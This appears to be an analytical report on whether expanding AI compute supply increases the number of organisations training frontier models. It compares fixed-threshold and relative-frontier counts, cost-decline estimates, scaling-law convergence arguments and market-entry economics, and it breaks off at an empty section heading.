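# Whether Expanding Compute Supply Increases the Number of Actors Training Frontier AI Models

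## The question and its terms

The question is whether a growing supply of computing capacity increases the number of organisations that train frontier AI models. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computation, known as *compute*, a word also used for the hardware that supplies it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the total processing power of the world's AI chips roughly tripled during 2025. The cost of a unit of computation also falls over the long run. Newcomers might use the extra capacity to train models that only a handful of companies could afford before, or the leading companies might take most of it and train still larger models. Both can happen at once, so the count depends on which of two meanings of "frontier" is used.

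### Training runs and what they take

A model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters. In a training run, a cluster of chips works through a body of data and adjusts the parameters again and again until the model predicts that data well. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations in this process, which is different from a machine's speed in operations per second. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic. The compute of a run is a simple product:

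training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, but chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that a close relative of the H100 reaches 15 to 35 per cent of its peak in the main phase of training. At 25 per cent, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 5,200 H100s for ninety days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs ten times as many to finish in the same time.

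The leading developers have far more than that. Analysts count different chips in *H100-equivalents*, a unit equal to the processing performance of one H100. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A developer with few chips cannot make up the difference by training for years, because better hardware and methods arrive during a long run. Epoch AI judges runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomical, so making a run larger beyond that point requires more or faster chips at the same time.

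The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, using a rental price they call optimistic and leaving out staff and experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went on trial runs, synthetic data and models that were never released. A developer that learns from the leaders what works might avoid some of this spending, though Denain and Wu find their three cases inconclusive on this point. An organisation that can pay for one large run may therefore still be unable to develop a frontier model.

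### Compute as a rough proxy for capability

Researchers count FLOP partly because outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of training data, and developers can calculate it before training begins. Compute also tracks cost, which matters in determining who can afford to train frontier models.

The deeper reason is the *scaling laws*, empirical regularities that relate training compute to a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so compute is a weaker proxy for capability than for loss, and weaker still for risk. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that greater scale accounted for about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models.

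Compute is not sufficient on its own, though. Chips produce little without good data and engineers who can keep thousands of them working on one job. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model compute as the main determinant of capability but note both limits.

Post-training, the additional training that turns a raw model into a useful one, weakens the link further. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. When they wrote, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data) usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run, so they recommended leaving it out of the measurement. That advice is now out of date. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because the company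 had focused on scaling up post-training.

Developers can also use more computation during *inference*, when the model is in use, by having it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) instead proposes using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, which it describes as imperfect.

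By contrast, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best performance anyone has reached after post-training rises consistently with initial training compute. The two findings are compatible, because more training compute raises the performance a developer can hope to reach, while individual models fall short of that limit by very different amounts. Training compute is probably good enough for counting developers, provided nobody treats a place on the list as a capability score.

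### From chip to developer

*Compute supply* means the AI computing capacity that is installed and working. Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei design and sell AI chips, and Google and Amazon also design their own. Buyers need time to install the chips in data centres, connect them and supply power and cooling, so sales run ahead of working capacity. Epoch AI estimates that cumulative sales reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with 12 to 16 million in operation, depending on the assumed delay between sale and use. Announced capacity can be larger still. The cloud company CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists about 3.1 gigawatts of contracted power and a little over 0.85 gigawatts in active use.

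A few very large operators, called hyperscalers, own most of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, that Google alone owns about a quarter, and that all Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent. All five hyperscalers except Meta are major cloud providers that rent part of their capacity to others.

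A developer can get chips in three ways:

- *Ownership.* SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has trained its models mainly in its own data centres in Memphis. Owning means raising the capital and finding the electricity.
- *Long contract.* OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all of it from cloud providers. CoreWeave's customers mostly sign take-or-pay contracts, under which they pay for the capacity whether or not they use it, and its committed contracts average about five years.
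- *Hourly rental.* CoreWeave also sells capacity on demand. This suits experiments and small runs, but a developer that needs thousands of connected chips for three months has to find them all free at once.

CoreWeave finances its construction mainly with debt backed by those long contracts. Much new capacity therefore has a customer before it is built, and lenders must trust that customer to pay for years. A well-funded laboratory can earn that trust more easily than a new entrant.

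Only part of the world's compute goes to training. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Likely users of the rest include recommendation systems, smaller developers and companies running other people's models. Even OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving its users in 2025.

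### Four things "more compute" may mean

People who say that compute is becoming more plentiful may have any of four changes in mind.

They may mean that more chips are in use, or that each operation costs less. Pilz and colleagues report that the operations per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years. They may also mean better algorithms, which raise *algorithmic efficiency*, the performance that a given amount of training compute yields. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in one image-recognition task halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Or they may mean easier access, such as shorter contracts, smaller minimum orders, or a public programme that hands out computing time.

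The distinction matters because these changes do not always happen together. The installed stock kept growing in 2026, yet Epoch AI's figures show that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of the year, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that even six-year-old chips cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Ownership became more concentrated during a period of rapid building. Epoch AI calculates that the five hyperscalers' share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Algorithms can improve without any new chips. Anthropic's agreement to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre moved some 300,000 H100-equivalents from one frontier developer to another without changing the world's supply.

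The effect on entry differs too. More chips help a newcomer only if the newcomer can get some. Cheaper operations and better algorithms let more actors reach a given level of performance, and they also give the richest developers more for their money.

### Who counts as an actor

A *developer* is an organisation that trains a large model from scratch, rather than adapting or running someone else's. Most cases are easy to classify, but three are difficult.

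A company might download an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and fine-tune it for legal work. Its product may be close to the frontier in that field, but this report treats the company as an adapter rather than a developer, because it relied on another organisation to train the model and publish it. Including such companies would inflate the count with actors that may be unable to train a frontier model themselves. Regulators may draw the line elsewhere. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) points out that the EU's rules could reach companies that modify a model. The line will also blur if post-training keeps growing, since a company might one day spend more on adapting a model than the original developer spent on training it.

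When a laboratory is part of a conglomerate, the relevant quantity is the compute the laboratory can use, which may be much less than its parent owns. Google DeepMind trains its own models and clearly counts as one developer. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but it allots roughly half of its capacity to its cloud business and uses some of the rest for search, advertising and video. Epoch AI's median estimate for DeepMind is about 1.6 million, with a range from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, so a model's developer sometimes competes directly with the owner of the hardware it uses.

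If eight universities pool their time on a government-funded supercomputer to train one model, they count as one actor, because they jointly decide to start a single training run. If they instead split the time and each trained its own model, they would count as eight actors, each with roughly an eighth of the compute. In both cases the government supplies compute, and it counts as an actor only if one of its own agencies does the training.

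### Two meanings of "frontier"

A *fixed threshold* is a constant level of training compute or capability, such as the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The *relative frontier* includes every model whose training compute is within a stated factor, usually ten, of the largest training run so far, so it rises whenever someone trains a model with more compute. Kumar and Manning use both measures, and forecast that the number of models above fixed thresholds will rise steeply while the number within the relative frontier stays roughly level.

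An invented example shows how this can happen. Five developers each train one model a year, and all five increase their training compute sixfold from the first year to the second. The figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 10.

| Developer | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 300 |
| B | 20 | 120 |
| C | 6 | 36 |
| D | 2 | 12 |
| E | 0.5 | 3 |
| **Number above the fixed threshold** | **2** (A, B) | **4** (A, B, C, D) |
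| **Number within ten times of the largest run** | **3** (A, B, C) | **3** (A, B, C) |

The count above the fixed threshold doubles, but the count at the relative frontier stays at three, because equal growth at any rate doesn't change the ratios between the five actors. Only uneven growth can change that count. If A had grown tenfold, to 500, the cut-off would have risen to 50 and C would have dropped out, leaving two. If D had grown twentyfold, to 40, there would have been four. Whether more supply adds actors at the relative frontier therefore depends on how the supply is distributed.

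As algorithms improve, a training run of 10^25 FLOP also produces a more capable model each year, and developers using less compute eventually match models that once required more than 10^25 FLOP. A count of runs above that threshold can therefore understate how many organisations can reach a given capability.

Epoch AI has used a third definition, in which a model is frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. This definition works well for measuring growth rates but is less useful for counting developers, because it limits the group to ten models however many developers there are.

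### Why the number matters

People who want more developers are usually concerned about market power. If three companies train all the best models, their customers have little bargaining power over prices or terms of use, and a country without its own developer depends on decisions made abroad. Pilz and his co-authors add that leading developers may keep their position through network effects and economies of scale even after losing their technical advantage.

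Others worry about safety. Pilz and his co-authors expect coordination to become harder, and accidents and misuse more likely, as more actors become able to train models with dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons. Five companies, for example, could agree to test models before release more easily than fifty could. Heim and Koessler point out that each additional developer above a regulatory threshold means an agency has one more to supervise, and later entrants tend to be smaller and less able to afford compliance.

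These two groups often have different counts in mind. Competition for the best models depends mostly on the number of developers at the relative frontier, because last year's model puts only limited pressure on the price of this year's. The spread of a dangerous capability depends on the number above a fixed level, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when a better one appears. Both groups would be disappointed if three developers were at the relative frontier and sixty were above the dangerous level.

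## How cheaper compute changes who can train a given model

The two counts diverge because cheaper training helps rich developers as well as poor ones. Pilz and colleagues built a simple formal model of this, adapting earlier work by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe on data efficiency. The model assumes that budgets stay constant, each dollar buys more every year, and the target is a fixed level of performance. Its direct result therefore applies to a fixed threshold. Extending it to the relative frontier takes one more step and gives a very different answer.

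### From spending to performance

A developer spends *i* dollars on training compute. The number of operations it gets, *b*, depends on how much computation a dollar buys, which Pilz and his co-authors write as a function f_h, with h for hardware:

b = f_h(i)

The developer then uses those operations to train a model with performance *p*, which depends on algorithmic efficiency, f_a:

p = f_a(b)

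Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a language model's loss. Pilz and colleagues keep it separate from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world, because performance improves smoothly while a capability may appear abruptly. Putting the first equation into the second gives performance as a function of money:

p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

The function f_c, called *compute efficiency*, gives the performance that a given sum of money can buy. That performance rises each year because hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better.

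In the model, cheaper compute has two effects. A developer that spends the same amount gets higher performance, which is the *performance effect*. A developer can also reach a given level of performance for less money, which is the *access effect*. If a million dollars buys more performance this year than last year, and a smaller budget always gives lower performance, then some sum below a million must be enough for last year's level. On a graph of performance against spending, the whole curve moves up, which is the same as moving left. Both effects come from this one shift, so a general fall in cost can't help small developers without also helping large ones.

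The cost of training a model to a given level of performance has fallen steeply where researchers could measure it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of a little under fourfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would be a fall of about threefold a year.

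### Three budgets and one level of performance

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the model with three kinds of actor. A large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, perhaps a company that builds AI into its products, spends a fair amount without trying to lead. A compute-limited actor is an academic, a small collective or an individual. They suppose that a "Capability X" appears once performance passes a certain level, which nobody can reach at first. As costs fall, the large investor reaches it first, then the secondary actor, and finally the compute-limited actor. By then the large investor is far beyond X and has probably found capabilities that the other two can't yet reproduce.

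Suppose the three actors have $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million to spend on a training run. Suppose also that training a model to a given level of performance costs $1 billion today, and that this cost falls to a quarter of its previous value each year. After *t* years, it is $1 billion ÷ 4^t.

| Year | Cost of the level | Developers who can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1 |
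| 1 | $250 million | 1 |
| 2 | $63 million | 2 |
| 3 | $16 million | 2 |
| 4 | $4 million | 3 |

The second developer reaches the level when 4^t = 10, after about 1.7 years, and the third when 4^t = 100, after about 3.3 years. Each tenfold reduction in budget adds another 1.7 years, so a developer with $1 million would reach it after about five years. The number of developers that can reach the fixed level rises from one to three without any of them raising more money.

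### How fast the cost falls

The growth rates in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) imply a factor close to four. The paper assumes that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much, for a combined factor of 3.9. The 2.8 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling halved about every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gain from better algorithms at two to six times a year.

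Work on the price of running models points to a similar figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. It then estimates that algorithms account for about threefold a year, using only open models to limit the effect of changing profit margins and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares these estimates with a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and notes that they agree well.

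The agreement may be partly luck, because other estimates are much higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds, for each of a series of capability levels, the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell about sixtyfold a year on average, using weights the author chose by judgement. This is the kind of progress that matters for the access effect, since it concerns levels that somebody has already reached. The estimate rests on few data points, however. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of the method could produce a rate of 5^12 a year, by compounding over twelve months a fivefold saving between two models released one month apart.

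Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and settles on about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Its author, who helped to produce some of the estimates, calls the evidence shoddy and says that the guess might change from day to day. One difficulty is that nobody outside the laboratories has enough data on post-training compute. The range changes the example a great deal:

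| Yearly gain from software | Yearly fall in cost, with hardware at 1.4 | $100 million is enough after | $10 million is enough after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 times | 6.8 years | 13.7 years |
| 2 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 years | 4.5 years |
| 2.8 times | about 4 times | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 10 times | 14 times | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 50 times | 70 times | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |

The top row applies to thresholds set in FLOP, because only cheaper hardware helps a developer perform more operations. A developer with a tenth of the money needed to cross such a threshold would therefore have to wait almost seven years, though it might match the performance of models at the threshold in under two years.

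Even that may be optimistic for the next few years. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, Matsuoka (2026) assumes that the cost of an operation falls by 25 per cent a year if memory prices return to normal from 2028, and by 10 per cent if the current shortage of memory chips lasts until 2030. At 10 per cent a year, a tenfold fall would take about 22 years. So if the number of models above a FLOP threshold grows quickly, this must be mostly because developers are spending more.

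### Software gains that depend on size

The model also assumes that an improvement in algorithms helps everyone equally, which may be badly wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer language model designs at different amounts of compute. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one piece at a time, while the transformer, which replaced it, processes a whole passage in parallel. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending a line through these results to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of over 20,000 times.

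Most of that total comes from two changes, the move to transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data. Both bring larger gains in larger runs. Much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have been developers getting more out of these two as they used more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been far smaller without growth in compute.

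Among the three developers, f_a therefore improves more for the one with $1 billion than for the one with $10 million. The small developer still gains, but the curve steepens as it rises and the gap in performance widens. It is hard to say how much weight to put on this, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the line extends five orders of magnitude beyond that. The experiments also leave out improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks account for a large part of recent progress.

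Some of the gains from data depend on other developers' models. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. More recently, MiniMax may have done something similar with Claude. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that the company extracted over 13 million exchanges from it. Such methods let developers catch up with much less compute, but they require a more capable model to learn from, and that model's developer can try to block them.

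### Why the price cancels at the relative frontier

Suppose that everybody pays the same price π for an operation. A developer with budget i can then perform i ÷ π operations, and the leader, with budget i_max, can perform i_max ÷ π. The developer is within a factor of ten of the leader if

i ÷ π ≥ (1/10) × (i_max ÷ π)

The price appears on both sides, and multiplying through by π removes it:

i ≥ i_max ÷ 10

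The price of compute cancels out, so whether a developer is at the relative frontier depends only on the ratio of budgets. If compute became a thousand times cheaper and budgets didn't change, the same developers would be at the relative frontier. For a fixed threshold of T operations, however, a developer needs a budget of i ≥ π × T, where π is the price per operation, so every fall in the price lowers the budget required.

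In the example, the developer with $100 million is exactly at the edge of the relative frontier every year, and the one with $10 million is always outside it. When the $10 million developer reaches the original level after 3.3 years, the leader's $1 billion buys a hundred times as much as it did at the start, including gains from algorithms. Algorithmic improvements also cancel out if every developer has them, because they multiply everyone's results by the same number. The cost of experiments and failed runs cancels out too, as long as it takes up the same proportion of each developer's budget.

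The derivation's weak point is its assumption that every developer pays the same price for compute. Pilz and colleagues expect companies that design their own chips to get them earlier and more cheaply than outside customers do. If the leader pays 30 per cent less per operation than everyone else, a follower needs 14 per cent of the leader's budget to stay within a factor of ten, and the developer with $100 million no longer does. A 30 per cent discount for followers would lower the requirement to 7 per cent. Price differences between developers can therefore change how many stay within that range, although a change in the general price level cannot.

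The gap also depends on the leader continuing to spend. If it stopped, the number of operations in its largest run would no longer grow, and cheaper hardware would gradually let others match it. The developer with $10 million, a hundredfold behind, would need the price of compute to fall tenfold, which would again take almost seven years at a rate of 1.4 times a year.

### What the largest runs cost

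Leading developers do not appear to be holding their budgets constant. Pilz and colleagues report that investment by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years earlier. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) quotes Amodei's forecast that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024 and up to $10 billion within the following two years.

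Outside estimates have stayed well below his forecast. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, as of July 2026, in the hundreds of millions of dollars at 2023 prices, about ten times the figure for GPT-4. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost $350 million at the rental price Heim and Koessler used. Matsuoka assumes $1.5 billion for a frontier run in 2026.

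These numbers measure somewhat different things. The database spreads the price of hardware over its working life and counts only the months a run used it. It can't include runs whose developers have disclosed too little. It also leaves out the cost of research staff, which Epoch AI's 2024 cost study put at 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a model, compared with 47 to 67 per cent for hardware and only 2 to 6 per cent for energy. The leader's budget is probably around $1 billion for now, though that figure could be off by a factor of two or three.

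The growth of frontier training budgets matters more than their exact size. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining factor of 3.6 to rising budgets. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a slower growth rate for compute and estimates that budgets grow by a factor of 3.0 a year. Companies' spending on compute has grown at similar rates, about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, although this spending includes the cost of serving customers.

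If the leader in the example triples its budget every year while the other developers' budgets stay the same, it is spending $6.2 billion by the time the second developer reaches the original level, and $38 billion when the third does. The leader's spending doesn't affect when they reach that level, which depends only on their own budgets and the falling cost. But the second developer immediately drops out of the relative frontier. The number of developers above the fixed level therefore rises from one to three, while the number at the relative frontier falls from two to one.

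OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024. Denain and Wu's percentages imply about $32 million for MiniMax and $27 million for Z.ai over roughly the following year, so OpenAI outspent each of them by more than fifteen to one. Both companies publish models that people compare with the leaders' models, which suggests that a developer can spend less than a tenth as much as the leaders and still come quite close in quality.

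Matsuoka expects the difference to become extreme. In his scenarios, a frontier run costs $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, while the cost of reproducing the previous frontier's capability falls from tens of millions of dollars today towards $5 million. These figures follow from his assumptions, chiefly that leaders increase their compute 2.5-fold a year. The $5 million covers distillation and further training on top of an open-weight model, so whoever spends it is an adapter rather than a developer.

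### Secret methods, released models and ceilings

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out an advantage of large laboratories, which can hire many of the best researchers and tend to find better algorithms first. In 2019 OpenAI published the architecture, data and methods behind GPT-2, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost none of this information. When leaders keep their methods secret, other developers get the improvements through leaks, through staff who change jobs, or by finding them independently. The follower's f_a then lags behind the leader's, and the follower takes longer to reach any given level than the example suggests.

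Released models have the opposite effect, at least on capability. In the basic model, an actor has only the capabilities of models it has trained. In practice, it can pay for access to a leader's model, download an open-weight one, or steal one. Meta's release of Llama 2 in 2023 gave small companies a model that few of them could have trained. Such access spreads capability much faster than falling costs do, but it adds no developers and may reduce their number, since a company with a good free model has less reason to train its own. Later, alongside its counts of models, the report covers how far open-weight models lag behind the best ones.

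The leader's advantage may also stop growing because there is little room left to improve on a task. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending could hardly improve them. The ceiling can also be practical. A voice-controlled device that only needs to recognise a fixed set of commands gains nothing from recognising rare words more accurately. Once the leader reaches such a ceiling, it benefits less from the performance effect, while the access effect continues for everyone else and smaller developers catch up.

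Even then, a leader may keep its customers, for instance by building its chatbot into office software they already use, as Google did. In some markets, a small lead is also worth a lot. A trading firm whose system is slightly faster than its rivals' can take most of the profit, and a lawyer can win a case with a slightly better argument. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating such markets with a marginal advantage.

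### Does the remaining gap matter?

Suppose, then, that the ratio of budgets keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the difference in quality will disappear anyway, because returns to compute diminish. They start from a scaling law for loss:

L = A × C^(−α) + L0

C is effective compute, meaning operations multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. L0 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because human text is never fully predictable. The other constants, A = 1,070 and α = 0.155, come from the literature. Because the exponent α is so small, halving the removable part of the loss takes almost ninety times as much compute.

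They then compare two developers who both start with $1,000. One, whose model they call "meek", spends $1,000 every year and benefits only from better hardware and algorithms, so its effective compute grows about fourfold a year. The other also raises its budget 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows about fourteenfold. Write s for the shared growth factor, g for the growth of the leader's budget and C0 for the compute both start with. After t years the difference in loss is

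A × (s^t × C0)^(−α) − A × ((s × g)^t × C0)^(−α)

L0 has cancelled. Both terms shrink towards zero, and the leader's shrinks faster. The difference is therefore zero at the start, grows while the leader pulls ahead, and then closes as the leader runs out of loss to remove. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

t = ln[ln(s × g) ÷ ln(s)] ÷ (α × ln g)

With their parameters this is 3.3 years. Neither A nor C0 appears in the formula, so the starting budget makes no difference to the timing. The exponent makes a large one. An older scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues has an exponent of 0.057, which moves the peak to about nine years (Gundlach and colleagues say about ten). Their formula for the difference gives these values:

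| Years from equal budgets | Fixed budget | Leader's budget | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $3,570 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $1,000 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $1,000 | over $100 trillion | 0.01 |

The paper counts time from when the fixed budget was enough to train the best model in the world, which it places in 2017 for $1,000. The argument doesn't require anyone to spend $100 trillion on a training run, which nobody will do. If the leader's budget stopped growing, shared progress would still bring both developers closer to L0, and the difference between them would shrink.

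To give the loss a more concrete meaning, they estimate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of the two models predicts it better, with a 5 per cent chance of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens (short pieces of words) of ordinary text at the peak and about 220 after twenty years. They note that specialised questions would distinguish the models sooner. They also translate loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and find the same rise and fall. Requiring several correct answers in a row makes the leader's advantage last longer.

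The paper has little evidence from real models about who can train them. Models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use have come much closer to the best available, which fits the theory. But a rich developer may have trained them, so this shows that users with little money can get good models and tells us almost nothing about who can train one. The paper had no compute figures for training, so it used the number of parameters instead, which it calls a very rough measure. By that measure, the gap between small and large models looks constant or even growing, and the paper describes the data as inconclusive. It also says it is uncertain whether the theory covers models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, since L0 comes from the limits of imitating human text. Much current training uses these methods.

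Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three of those researchers, have since narrowed the claim by showing that convergence depends on how performance is measured. They consider any measure P that improves smoothly, or at least never gets worse, as effective compute grows. As before, two developers' compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other.

If P has an upper limit, as a test score from 0 to 100 per cent does, the gap between the two developers always closes eventually. Both approach the limit, the slower one later, and the leader cannot go past it.

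If P has no upper limit, the gap closes if and only if P grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (This holds for measures whose rate of growth relative to log log C eventually moves in one direction only.) Each developer's compute grows exponentially, so its logarithm grows in a straight line. The two lines have different slopes, and the ratio between the two logarithms settles at a constant. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so with the growth rates above, the gap on a log log C measure settles at about 0.66.

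| How performance grows with compute C | Gap between the two developers |
|---|---|
| Approaches a limit | Closes |
| log log C | Settles at a constant |
| log C | Grows by the same amount each year |
| A positive power of C | Grows exponentially |

Log log C grows so slowly that most unlimited measures of practical interest exceed it, so the question is usually whether the measure has a limit. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code every few hours and wants each stretch of work between checks to be correct. Her measure can't go above 100 per cent, so as models improve she will notice less and less difference between the cheap model and the best one. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the model can complete with acceptable reliability. His measure has no limit, so the best model stays ahead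 for as long as the leading developer keeps outspending the rest.

The gap between a cheap model and the best one can be small on single steps but large on long tasks. Suppose a task has many steps and a model has a small probability ε of failing at each one. The longest task it completes half the time then has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. If ε is 1 per cent for the cheap model and 0.1 per cent for the best one, they succeed at a single step 99 and 99.9 per cent of the time, a difference that hardly matters to someone who checks every step. But the longest tasks they complete half the time have about 69 and 693 steps, and this length grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

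Chess shows that both descriptions can be true of one field. Any budget smartphone now beats the world champion, so a person who only wants to beat a human gains nothing from using the strongest chess program. When programs play each other, more compute still gives an advantage.

Fogelson and colleagues also estimate how the gap would develop on the time-horizon measure of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. They find that a developer with a constant budget moves along the trend at about 55 per cent of the leader's speed, so after ten years it would be where the leader was after five and a half. If the length of task doubles every seven months, as they assume, the leader's model could by then handle tasks some 200 times as long as the other developer's model could. METR's more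 recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter, which would make the difference larger. They call the exercise stylised, and it is hard to treat as a forecast.

Convergence on limited measures requires some shared progress in hardware and algorithms, and it takes longer the more that leaders keep secret. The gap widens before it closes, possibly for many years, and the mathematics does not imply that a developer outside the relative frontier now will be close enough to compete within a useful time. Measures of dangerous capabilities can be limited or unlimited. Whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen is a limited measure, so many developers would eventually reach it, but the number of targets an attacker can hit at once has no such limit.

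Some rewards, such as a government contract for the best model, go to whoever is ahead and are worth the same however small the lead. Fogelson and colleagues accept that their framework cannot handle this case. A leader in such a market has reason to keep raising its budget even after extra compute has almost stopped improving the model, and the falling price of compute does nothing to bring its rivals within a factor of ten. These models take budgets as given, and how much firms choose to spend when they compete in this way is a question for economics.

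## Why a larger market may not hold more leading firms

A developer decides how much to spend partly in response to its rivals. Economists who study market entry treat that spending as a choice and ask how many firms can earn it back. That number depends largely on whether extra spending wins customers. If every firm needs the same training run and gains nothing from a larger one, cheaper compute lets more firms enter, much as it does at a fixed threshold. If a larger run makes a better product, firms may put the savings into larger runs, and the number of firms at the relative frontier may not change.

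### A cost that firms cannot choose

Suppose customers spend a total of S dollars a year on AI models, whatever the price. N identical firms share the market, and each must spend F a year on training before it can sell anything. Assume also *Cournot competition*, in which each firm decides how much to sell while taking its rivals' quantities as given. Duvall and Ford (2001), in *Changing Industry Structure*, work through this case with telephone and cable companies in mind. The price settles at N ÷ (N − 1) times the cost of supplying one more unit, so a fraction 1/N of every sale remains to pay for training. Each firm's sales are S/N, which gives

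gross profit = (S/N) × (1/N) = S/N²

New firms enter as long as this exceeds F. Entry stops when S/N² = F, so

N = √(S/F)

With S at $100 billion and F at $4 billion, the market holds five firms. If cheaper compute cuts F to $1 billion, it holds ten. A fourfold fall in cost only doubles the number of firms because each firm then has half the sales, and competition also halves the margin. Making the market four times as large instead would also double the number.

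Duvall and Ford also vary the toughness of price competition by multiplying gross profit by a number φ, which is 1 under Cournot competition and falls towards 0 as firms undercut each other more aggressively. If φ is 0.25, the market that held ten firms holds five. At φ = 0 (*Bertrand competition*), two firms with identical products would cut their prices until neither earned anything towards its training costs. A second firm that foresees this stays out, leaving only one in the market. A price war among AI developers may therefore mean that the market will hold fewer of them later.

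### Spending that buys quality

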